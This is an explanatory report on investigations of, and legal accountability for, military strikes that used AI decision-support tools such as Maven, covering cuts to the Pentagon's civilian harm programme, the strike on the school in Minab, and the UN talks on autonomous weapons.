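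A government that sees a supplier's influence as a danger is unlikely to give the company full information about its strikes. It could still require suppliers to keep every version of the software they deliver, so that investigators can rerun the one used in a strike. Palantir and Central Command have made dozens of upgrades to Maven since the strike on Minab. Unless someone saved the February version and the data it held on the day of the strike, investigators can't test whether it would have displayed a warning about the school.

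## Do armed forces investigate and correct their own strikes?

Armed forces investigate some of their strikes, but usually without visiting the site, and they seldom punish anyone or pay compensation afterwards. According to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Series*, the force that caused the harm normally conducts the first inquiry. This is practical because that force holds the strike log, the drone video and the crew's account, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding.

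### From allegation to finding

A civilian harm assessment is a military's own inquiry into whether a strike hurt civilians. The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War, and the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes how US commands are supposed to carry one out:

1. A cell at the regional command receives a report, perhaps from a pilot, a newspaper, an aid group or a relative of the dead.
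2. The cell checks that the report gives a date, a time and a specific place, and some sign that US forces caused harm there. If not, it tries to get the missing details from the source.
3. Staff compare the report with records of US operations. If they find no operation that could have caused the harm, they may recommend stopping.
4. People who had no direct part in the strike study the video, intelligence and outside evidence. They decide whether it is "more likely than not" that US forces harmed civilians.
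5. A commander approves the finding, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation.

"More likely than not" is a fairly generous standard, but staff can reject a true report of civilian harm before they apply it. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of true reports give a precise enough location, staff find the right strike for 70 per cent of those, and the evidence persuades them for 60 per cent of the reports that remain. Even if everyone acted in good faith, they would accept only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 per cent, of the true reports.

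Some dismissals of civilian harm claims are correct, because another air force dropped the bomb or the dead man was a fighter. But valid claims can also be dismissed, because witnesses rarely know a building's coordinates and the strike log can be wrong, as it was for the water plant in Qaiyara. Reviewers may also be watching the same video in which the crew saw no civilians.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, also found that the Joint Staff's guidance set no minimum standard for these assessments, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult. Two commands could therefore reach different findings on the same evidence.

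### What investigators did in practice

*In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, analysed 228 US investigations of alleged civilian casualties between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in only 16 per cent of them, The Intercept (2020) reported. According to The Nation (2024), they interviewed American military witnesses but almost entirely ignored victims, survivors and relatives.

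That 16 per cent probably overstates how often the military visits the scene of an alleged strike, because most incidents in the study never reached a formal investigation. Site visits are dangerous in a war, but investigators can often interview local people by telephone or through an aid group. A neighbour can tell them that the "barracks" in the target file had been a clinic for years, which aerial video may not show.

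In 2021 the New York Times published a larger collection, more than 1,300 military assessments of alleged civilian harm in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Azmat Khan, who reported the survey in northern Iraq, obtained them through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. The military accepted 216 of the allegations, about one in six. Its investigators visited one site and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. The files recorded no finding of wrongdoing and no disciplinary action, and the newspaper counted fewer than a dozen condolence payments.

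The Times found that misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents but accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Incidents involving misidentification therefore harmed, on average, more than twice as many people as other incidents. The Joint Chiefs' estimate may be higher because of different definitions. If nobody noticed a family in a correctly identified building, an analyst could classify the error as either a misidentification or a failure to detect civilians. Other causes in the files included poor video and people entering the area after the crew had fired.

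Even a fuller investigation may tell the public little. The Pentagon reviewed a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, but classified the entire investigation and released a two-page summary, according to Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*.

### Yemen in 2025

The latest annual report attributes 153 civilian deaths in 2025 to US operations, all in three air strikes in Yemen. To assess each strike, Central Command used intelligence, imagery and public sources. It conducted no site visits or witness interviews, saying the area was contested, and decided that ex gratia payments, which express sympathy without admitting fault, were "not appropriate". The Department of War does not explain why the payments were refused or what went wrong in any of the strikes. Fifteen other reports from Yemen were still under assessment in February 2026.

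The report gives inconsistent casualty figures for the strike near Saada on 28 April. The table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the text reverses the two numbers. The report's total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure, and would be 132 if the text were right. The table is probably correct, since Houthi authorities also reported 68 deaths at the time.

The three findings still have some value because the Pentagon accepted large death tolls within about a year, using evidence from outside the military. It has also reopened old cases. Africa Command had acknowledged that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, it examined the video with new methods, interviewed more people and accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. In Iraq, investigators visited the site of a 2018 raid in Al Baghdadi,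 spoke to witnesses and concluded that it had killed eight civilians. Both findings took years, too late to correct the campaigns in which the people died.

### The 2022 reform

The Kabul drone strike of 2021 and the Times investigation pushed the Pentagon to adopt a civilian harm plan the following year, according to ProPublica. The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a deadline of September 2025. It put specialists in the regional commands to study where civilians were before a strike and to investigate afterwards. Some worked as a "red team", which challenges a proposed target by looking for reasons the intelligence might be wrong.

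The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023, was set up to train these specialists, collect lessons and support the commands. Hiring was slow, but the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts by October 2024 (Stimson Center, 2024). Interviews with people harmed in US operations had been unusual, and Central Command presented its first under the new system the following month, two years into the plan.

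According to the DoD Inspector General, the programme's steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and even then it often used descriptions as vague as "combatant commands". A planned database would have stored reports of civilian harm in one place and in a standard form. The Inspector General describes it in one passage as on track for use in October 2025 and in another as unusable in tests. The Army stopped funding it before it was clear whether developers could fix it.

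The loss of the database matters because a single assessment may not reveal a pattern. If five commands each find that one of their strikes hit a building whose description was outdated, each may treat its case as bad luck. Someone who could search all five files would have reason to check the database that supplied the descriptions.

### From 40 staff to nine

In March 2025, defence officials told the New York Times that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was closing the Pentagon's civilian harm policy office and its new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (Ismay and Khan, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*). The centre survived in a much smaller form, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) and ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

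| | Staff before the cuts | Staff after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | just under 200 | about two dozen |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | about 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 |

The Department of War describes the centre's loss as about two-thirds, but a fall from 40 to nine is 78 per cent. Central Command had told Hegseth's staff that it needed at least nine people to function. (Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting gave its earlier strength as ten, not 16.)

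The Pentagon has given several reasons for the cuts. Its report on the centre refers to a "realignment of priorities and resources". An Army official described the change as streamlining, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), though another called it "strategic sidelining". The acting Army secretary argued that the programme was redundant and asked Congress to repeal the law behind it. Officials told ProPublica that Hegseth saw the work as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later told senior officers that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

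Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, gave the most formal defence in a December 2025 reply to the inspector general. He wrote that the Pentagon was complying with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. He added that the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee a working policy and the centre to perform specific tasks. The inspector general's recommendation for a compliance plan remained unresolved in May 2026.

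Most commanders wanted to keep the office, although they already had lawyers, intelligence staff and targeting officers. They would have gained from removing a redundant office, so their preference suggests it was not redundant. When Hegseth offered them a 65 per cent cut, a small office in Washington or abolition, nine chose the cut, which preserved the most, and two declined all three. Central Command warned that losing the staff would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

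Commanders may defend any staff they have, and their warnings were not measurements. In 2024 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to test whether the plan worked. The Pentagon refused, so neither supporters nor opponents can say how many deaths the programme prevented. The refusal reflects worse on the Pentagon than on the specialists, who had little time to show results.

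In April 2026, after the school strike in Minab, Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35 per cent of the old programme and the same share as in the option most commanders had chosen a year earlier. The proposal would also move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, which could make it easier to work with the Navy and Air Force. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a decision. In September an international group on protecting civilians, which the United States had helped to found, met at NATO headquarters, but the United States sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

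The remaining staff may have little influence on the most serious cases. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites current and former officials who say the centre may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Wes Bryant, who led its work on harm assessments until the cuts, believes the Pentagon keeps the centre open mainly to claim compliance with the law.

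### The AI assistant

The centre has also built an AI assistant, which runs on AskSage, an Army AI platform, and draws on the centre's guidance. Turse describes it as a way to speed up assessments. The Pentagon describes a narrower role, in which the assistant helps staff analyse information about the civilian environment during operations, such as where people live and which buildings they depend on. Nothing in the Pentagon's account suggests that the assistant decides whether a past strike killed civilians.

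During the Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2025, the centre tested a version connected to Maven. Staff validated civilian information in 97 per cent less time, according to the Department of War. The report gives no error rate, so the test does not establish whether staff missed a school or accepted an outdated description.

AI could also help with assessments after a strike, though it would not replace interviews or site visits. It could translate posts, group reports of the same incident and search the strike log for entries near the reported date and place. That might keep staff from dismissing true allegations because a witness spelled a village's name differently.

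The centre also commissioned a study of how to assess harm in a very large war. The study favoured using AI to analyse data and suggested that commanders might need estimates for a whole area instead of an inquiry into each incident. An area estimate could show that a campaign was killing more people than planners expected, but not why a missile hit a particular family's house or which database entry an analyst should correct.

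### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

The Israeli army set up its Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism in 2014. Officers outside the chain of command examine what the army calls exceptional incidents and pass their findings to the military advocate general, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The advocate general's office also advises commanders on targeting, so it may have to judge an attack that followed its own advice.

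After the 2014 war in Gaza, the only known charges concerned three soldiers accused of looting. For the war that began in 2023, Action on Armed Violence, a London research group, counted 52 cases up to June 2025 that the army had said it was investigating or would investigate. They ended as follows:

- One led to a prison sentence, for a soldier who had abused detainees.
- Five led to findings of error or misconduct without a prison sentence.
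- Seven closed without a finding of fault.
- Thirty-nine were still under review or had no published outcome.

Three-quarters of the cases therefore had no public result. The group relied on news coverage, so its list leaves out incidents that the army examined privately, and some open cases may yet lead to charges. But delays make investigation harder, because memories fade and units disperse. The decision on the World Central Kitchen strikes took more than two years. Quick dismissals, like the two in that case, can remove people who made a mistake without showing others which rule to change.

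### The Dutch inquiry into Hawija

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The bombs hit their target, but the explosives stored there blew up and devastated the surrounding district, killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government publicly accepted its role only in 2019, after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC identified the aircraft as Dutch. It later paid for community projects in the town but did not compensate families individually.

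An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American intelligence and could have known that civilians lived near the factory. It also found that the defence ministry had given parliament incomplete or incorrect information. Most of the danger came from secondary explosions, which the US collateral damage method leaves out.

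The commission could look beyond the pilot's decision to how the Netherlands joined the coalition and what ministers told parliament afterwards. But it depended on the ministry for evidence. Weeks after the commission reported, the ministry found video of the strike that it had believed lost.

Airwars compared several countries' policies and found that only the Netherlands had made tangible progress on protecting civilians, including public reporting and inquiries into allegations. It also found that US practice had regressed on almost every indicator since 2024. The Hawija case, in which survivors waited almost ten years for the inquiry's report, suggests that a government can learn from an outside inquiry but may need persistent journalists to prompt one.

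### What Congress is considering

The US Congress spent much of 2026 debating how to control military AI but gave less attention to what should happen after a strike goes wrong. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also create a store of incident reports covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Wilbanks and Chappell describe a similar reporting programme in the House version.

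Those measures would mainly help developers and commanders find technical faults. The Minab strike might not count as a technical fault, because software that faithfully displays an outdated label is working as designed. Congress could cover such cases by requiring a report whenever a strike hits a misidentified civilian site, whatever the suspected cause. Wilbanks and Chappell point out that none of the separate Senate bills on military AI covers reviews or investigations of civilian harm to which AI contributed.

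The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, comes closest to protecting the people who would do that work. It would require a civilian harm office within the Pentagon's policy staff. This would make the office harder to close, but the Pentagon has already satisfied a legal duty to have the centre by leaving only a few people in it. A requirement for a minimum number of staff, or for access to strike files, would be harder to evade.

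Neither chamber's text was final when the committees approved it. On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The two chambers normally negotiate a compromise and pass it in December or January, so they may still drop a provision that appears in either version.

### Questions that need a number for an answer

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Lawmakers can ask them without passing a new law, and members with security clearance can hear classified answers. The public might learn less, particularly if officials answer in private or say that an investigation is still under way, as Admiral Cooper did about Minab.

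Lawmakers would learn more by asking for numbers and documents than by asking general questions, which officials can answer with assurances that humans make the decisions. They could ask how many targets in Iran had expired database entries when US forces struck them, and how many of those an analyst had checked. They could also ask which strikes Maven supported, and how many allegations of harm from the campaign Central Command has closed because it could not find a matching strike. If nobody recorded some of this information, that is a problem for Congress to correct.

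The main obstacle is getting an answer. Committee leaders from the majority party decide which hearings to hold and whether to issue subpoenas, and they may not want to embarrass their own president. Congress has a stronger tool, which is its control of the budget. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on boats. Lawmakers could use the same method to get the Minab report.

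### Suspending a system after grave harm

In Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson proposes a faster response than a hearing. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the AI system in comparable missions while independent reviewers examined the data and the approval process. He compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once its service has failed too often. The Red Cross has similarly recommended that armed forces retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

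The staff about to use the system again would learn the most from an investigation. Officials reportedly knew within days that outdated information had caused the strike on Minab. A pause could have prompted them to check every other fixed building with an expired entry before attacking it.

A rule that suspended the whole platform could do harm, however. Hudson says Maven supported almost all of the American strikes in Iran, so suspending it entirely might stop the campaign or push staff back to slower methods with their own errors. His limit to "comparable missions" is therefore essential. Under that limit, commanders could have paused strikes on old fixed targets after Minab while continuing to attack missile launchers that crews could see.

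The pause should also not be treated as a finding that the software is at fault. Suppose one strike in 5,000 causes grave harm for reasons unrelated to AI. In a campaign of 13,500 strikes, the chance of at least one such incident would be 1 − (4,999/5,000)^13,500, or about 93 per cent, so the rule would very likely trigger a pause even if the software were faultless. Such pauses are acceptable if reviewers can rule out a shared cause within a few days, but much less so if each one lasts for months.

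Someone also has to decide when the evidence is credible. A commander under pressure to keep striking has a motive to wait, and an enemy has a motive to invent casualties. An inspector general with access to the strike log would be a better judge than either, as long as the president could not easily fire the inspector for ordering a pause.

### Investigating strikes like air crashes

Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* calls for independent investigations with binding access to evidence, modelled on the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Under those rules, the purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent another accident, and a separate process deals with blame. Investigators study the aircraft, the crew, the maintenance records and the instructions, then normally publish a report with recommendations.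 Other airlines can then fix the same problem before it causes another crash.

An equivalent inquiry into a strike could trace how a wrong label in a database led to the strike and share the lesson with every command, ally and supplier that uses the same software. Families would get an explanation, and analysts might speak more openly if investigators did not pass their statements to prosecutors. That would make some evidence unavailable for punishing anyone, so a separate disciplinary inquiry would have to collect its own.

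The aviation rules would not transfer easily to war. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, which for Minab would mean Iran, and the United States would never give Iran its target files. The rule has also led to a disputed inquiry in aviation. After Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, Iran led the investigation. Its report blamed mistakes by the air defence unit, an explanation that Canada and Ukraine rejected as inadequate.

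A national version is more realistic. After serious aircraft crashes, the US Air Force conducts a confidential safety investigation to prevent a repetition and a separate inquiry whose report it can publish. It could adapt this arrangement for strikes that kill civilians, with investigators from outside the command and a public report that leaves out intelligence sources. The Air Force has an incentive to understand its crashes because the next one may kill its own pilots. Mistaken strikes usually kill foreigners who cannot vote in the attacking country, so Congress would probably have to make the investigations compulsory.

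## Who can be held legally answerable?

An inquiry can establish how a strike went wrong without deciding who is legally responsible. A state may owe reparation even if none of its officers committed a crime. Individuals seldom face trial because most war crimes require intent. Companies that supply military software also have strong legal defences.

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy punished none of the ship's crew. Relatives of the dead sued the US government and the makers of Aegis, the ship's combat system, but an American appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The two governments settled in 1996, before any court had ruled on who was at fault. The United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims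 but did not admit liability.

### The state

International law holds a state responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is usually easy in an air war because armed forces are part of the state, and what they do on duty counts as its conduct even when an officer disobeys orders. A state that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, which according to Human Rights Watch includes compensation and rehabilitation.

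A state can be responsible for a strike even when no individual is guilty, because the claimant doesn't normally have to prove intent, or that any one person knew all the relevant facts. Suppose an analyst knows that a building is a school, a second officer selects it from an old database and a third approves the strike. None of them knowingly attacks a school. But all three work for the same state, and if it could feasibly have combined what they knew, it has failed in its duty to verify the target.

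AI makes little difference to whether a strike is attributed to a state, because a government cannot deny responsibility for software that its officers chose to use. But AI can make a breach harder to prove, because the claimant needs to know what the software displayed and which checks were possible.

Finding a court is usually the bigger problem. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, and families cannot bring one. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and in 2019 it ended a friendship treaty that had given Iran another way to sue. Courts in other countries normally have to respect a state's immunity. In 2012 the ICJ upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for war crimes its forces committed in the Second World War.

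Claims rarely succeed in the attacking state's own courts either. US law bars claims that arise from the military's combat activities, which is why the families in *Koohi* lost against the government. In Germany, relatives sued over a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. A German colonel had ordered the bombing of two stolen fuel tankers surrounded by a crowd. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case because the colonel had believed only insurgents were there. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that the German law on compensation for officials' misconduct did not apply to military operations abroad.

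### The analyst or operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, prosecutors must generally prove both intent and knowledge. An officer who believes that a school is a barracks intends to hit the building but not to attack a school. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask whether the officer's mistake was reasonable. The Rome Statute is more lenient, since even an unreasonable mistake is a defence if it means the officer lacked intent, although a very unreasonable mistake is harder for judges to believe.

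A strike can break the law of war without being a war crime. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. The US military found that some of its personnel had violated the law of war, but said this was not a war crime because they had not intended to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

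Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means recognising a serious risk and taking it anyway, is enough for a war crime, and the answer depends partly on which court hears the case. Human Rights Watch counts reckless violations as war crimes. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, says that under the Rome Statute even gross negligence is not enough. ICC judges have mostly read Article 30 of the statute strictly too, requiring that the accused was virtually certain of the consequence.

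Known error rates make this dispute more important. Suppose an officer approves 100 names from a list of suspected militants, and each name has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The officer can honestly say that each man is probably a militant. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 names are right is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A prosecutor could argue that the officer was virtually certain to be approving an attack on at least one civilian. The defence would reply that each strike had its own target, whom the officer believed to be a militant.

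The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't set a percentage for how much doubt is enough. A prosecutor's argument would be stronger against a commander who adopted Lavender's whole list of 37,000 names, knowing the reported error rate, than against an officer who saw only a few of the names.

### The commander

A commander who orders an attack is liable for it in the same way as anyone else who takes part. In late 2023, according to Scharf and Bazzy, Israel used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from his intercepted calls. Officers approved a strike on him despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians.

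Blaming the software would be a weak defense in this case, because people had forecast the destruction. An ICC prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The two sides would probably argue mainly about Biari's importance, and the AI tool would matter only if the commander had reason to doubt the location it gave.

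Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. This doctrine, called command responsibility, requires effective control over the subordinates, sufficient knowledge of their crimes, and a failure to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy say it is enough that the commander "should have known", whereas according to Just Security, the commander must have actually known or consciously disregarded clear information. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies the first test to military commanders and the second to other superiors, such as civilian officials.

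Under either test, the subordinates must have committed a crime. If they made an honest mistake, their commander had no crime to prevent. AI can make such cases more common, because subordinates who rely on a usually accurate system are less likely to know that they are attacking civilians.

### The developer and the supplier

The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. An engineer could be guilty of aiding a war crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Another provision covers people who contribute to a group's crime, but they must at least know that the group intends to commit it. Selling software that later makes a mistake meets neither requirement.

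Civil claims have a lower standard of proof. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

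The government contractor defence fits the helicopter escape hatch in *Boyle* better than it fits a machine-learning model, because a government can approve which way a hatch opens, but nobody can write a precise specification for how a model will label every building in Iran. A supplier could also lose the defence if it knew about a fault and did not disclose it.

The decision in *Koohi* is harder to overcome. The judges reasoned that in combat, neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom authorised force is directed. Families from Minab who sued Palantir in an American court would probably face the same objection.

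Even if a court agreed to hear such a case, the family would have to show whose error caused the death. One company may have trained the model and another designed the screen, while an intelligence agency supplied the data. Scharf and Bazzy call this the "problem of many hands", because so many people contribute that none has done enough to be blamed.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns changes its own rules through use, so its maker cannot fully predict what it will do and its operator cannot fully control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

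Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible, because the programmers may have warned that the aircraft could behave unexpectedly, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer is pointless. He held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

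In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch argued that commanders would often be unable to foresee an autonomous weapon's crimes and could not punish the weapon for them. It also argued that legal immunity would defeat most lawsuits against governments and manufacturers, and it called for a ban on such weapons.

One reply is that commanders answer for the decision to deploy. An officer who lays mines beside a village cannot predict who will step on them, but is plainly responsible for putting them there. The same reasoning applies to a commander who uses poorly tested software in a crowded city. It is weaker if the software passed demanding tests and then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, though a bomb with a hidden defect raises the same difficulty.

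Others point out that gaps in accountability existed before AI. Nobody went to prison for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade or the drone strike in Kabul. These cases are good evidence against the claim that AI created the problem, but they are little reason to accept more like them. Sparrow's argument applies less directly to decision-support software, because people still approve the targets.

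### Digital subordinates and war torts

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to close the accountability gap by adapting existing doctrines to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to test and update the software, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor it and stop it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the people responsible, who could include developers and procurement officers.

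They also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contributed to its unlawful results could be accessories. They base this on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader who helped arm the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. They prefer this to strict liability, which would let courts convict people without proof of fault and would probably require a new treaty.

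The duties Scharf and Bazzy describe are sensible, but their criminal theory has a serious weakness. Katanga contributed to crimes by people who intended them. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI cannot form intent, so software cannot supply the guilty mind that its users lacked. Programmers also rarely have the power over troops that command responsibility requires. The proposal would work best where somebody intended a crime and used software to commit it.

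In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed making states liable to pay compensation for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual was at fault. In 2022 she extended this to civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in war. A family would have to prove who caused the harm, but not an officer's state of mind.

The airliner settlement gives a rough idea of the cost. It provided $300,000 for each victim who earned a wage and $150,000 for each who did not. At those rates, and counting all 36 non-students as earners, the 156 deaths on the Minab prosecutor's list would cost $28.8 million. A government that fires missiles costing around $2 million each could afford that, which is also a reason to doubt that the payments would deter it much. A state could also pay without explaining the strike. The larger obstacle is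 that states would have to agree to the scheme.

### Applying the rules to Minab

On the facts reported so far, the United States probably broke its duty to take precautions. Just Security stresses that the school was a fixed building in a place US forces could observe, and that unclassified satellite images showed its civilian use. Rechecking it was therefore feasible unless time was too short. The United States chose when to start the war, and Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker cannot use time pressure it created as an excuse for skipping precautions.

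Just Security divides the duty to verify the target among Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commanders who approved the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency had to give them accurate data. A lawyer who saw only the agency's label for the target would have had no reason to object, so legal review could not replace a new photograph.

| Form of responsibility | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove | Fit with the known facts |
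|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | US forces hit the school and omitted a feasible check | Strong |
| War crime, requiring intent | Someone knew the building was a school and attacked it | Weak |
| War crime, if recklessness is enough | Someone recognised a serious risk and went ahead | Possible |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that a commander failed to prevent or punish | Weak |
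| Dereliction of duty under US military law | A service member neglected a duty that he or she knew of or should have known of | Strongest for individuals |

A case for recklessness would rest on CNN's report that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular commander saw a warning and recognised a serious risk of hitting civilians.

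Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the most realistic charge. It does not require intent to hit a school, but it would apply only to uniformed personnel, and it could be brought against a junior officer who skipped a check because a superior wanted targets quickly. If CNN's account is right, investigators should begin with the commanders who decided to bypass the alerts.

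Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit. If the second arrived less than a minute later, as one teacher said, there was almost no time to reassess. If the interval was longer, the failure to stop the later missiles would be harder to defend.

Just Security says that the law requires a thorough, independent and public investigation. The duty to investigate a credible allegation is well established and is included in US military rules, but it is less certain that the findings must be published. The ICC is unlikely to act because neither Iran nor the United States is a member, although Iran could accept its jurisdiction over the strike.

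### Do weapons reviews cover targeting software?

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Scharf and Bazzy find no customary rule that would oblige Israel to review new military technology.

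Software such as Lavender is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it may fall under the broader phrase "means or method of warfare". The case for a legal review is strong when a system's output regularly determines whom an army attacks. Reviewing every tool that helps people choose targets would be impractical, since even a digital map does that. The need for review should probably depend on how much the software influences the targeting decision, not on whether it is physically connected to a weapon.

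A review can be no more reliable than the testing behind it. Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are fielding AI before they understand its behaviour, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing software meant for another. Reviewers would also need to reassess the software after major updates. Reviewers of Maven might have examined how it displayed expired database entries, but they could not have checked the entry for each building.

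### Which rules would cover AI that only recommends targets?

Most proposed rules on military AI concern weapons that attack without human approval. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), distinguishes these weapons from AI that assists a human operator.

| Rule or process | Whom it binds | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
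|---|---|---|
| Duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution | All parties to a conflict | Yes, because they govern the attack itself |
| Article 36 reviews | Parties to the First Additional Protocol | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | The Pentagon | No |
| UN expert group's text of September 2026 | Nobody yet | Generally no |
| UN exchanges on military AI, June 2026 | Nobody | Yes, as a subject for discussion |

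The US directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It classes a weapon as autonomous if the weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, whom the directive defines as a person, as Sari (2026) notes. The directive is internal policy, so victims cannot sue under it and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The group's text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. An earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated".

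EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording might cover much more than the old. A program that analyses drone video could count as a component if its results can feed into an autonomous weapon, and might then need an Article 36 review. The group's chair said the change made no substantial difference. Either way, software that sends every target to an officer for approval would normally fall outside the definition.

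### The November 2026 review conference

Support for rules on autonomous weapons is broad. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Such resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states.

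The CCW decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto. Its review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the week. By the last night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with no settled legal status. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were removed at about 3.30 on Saturday morning.

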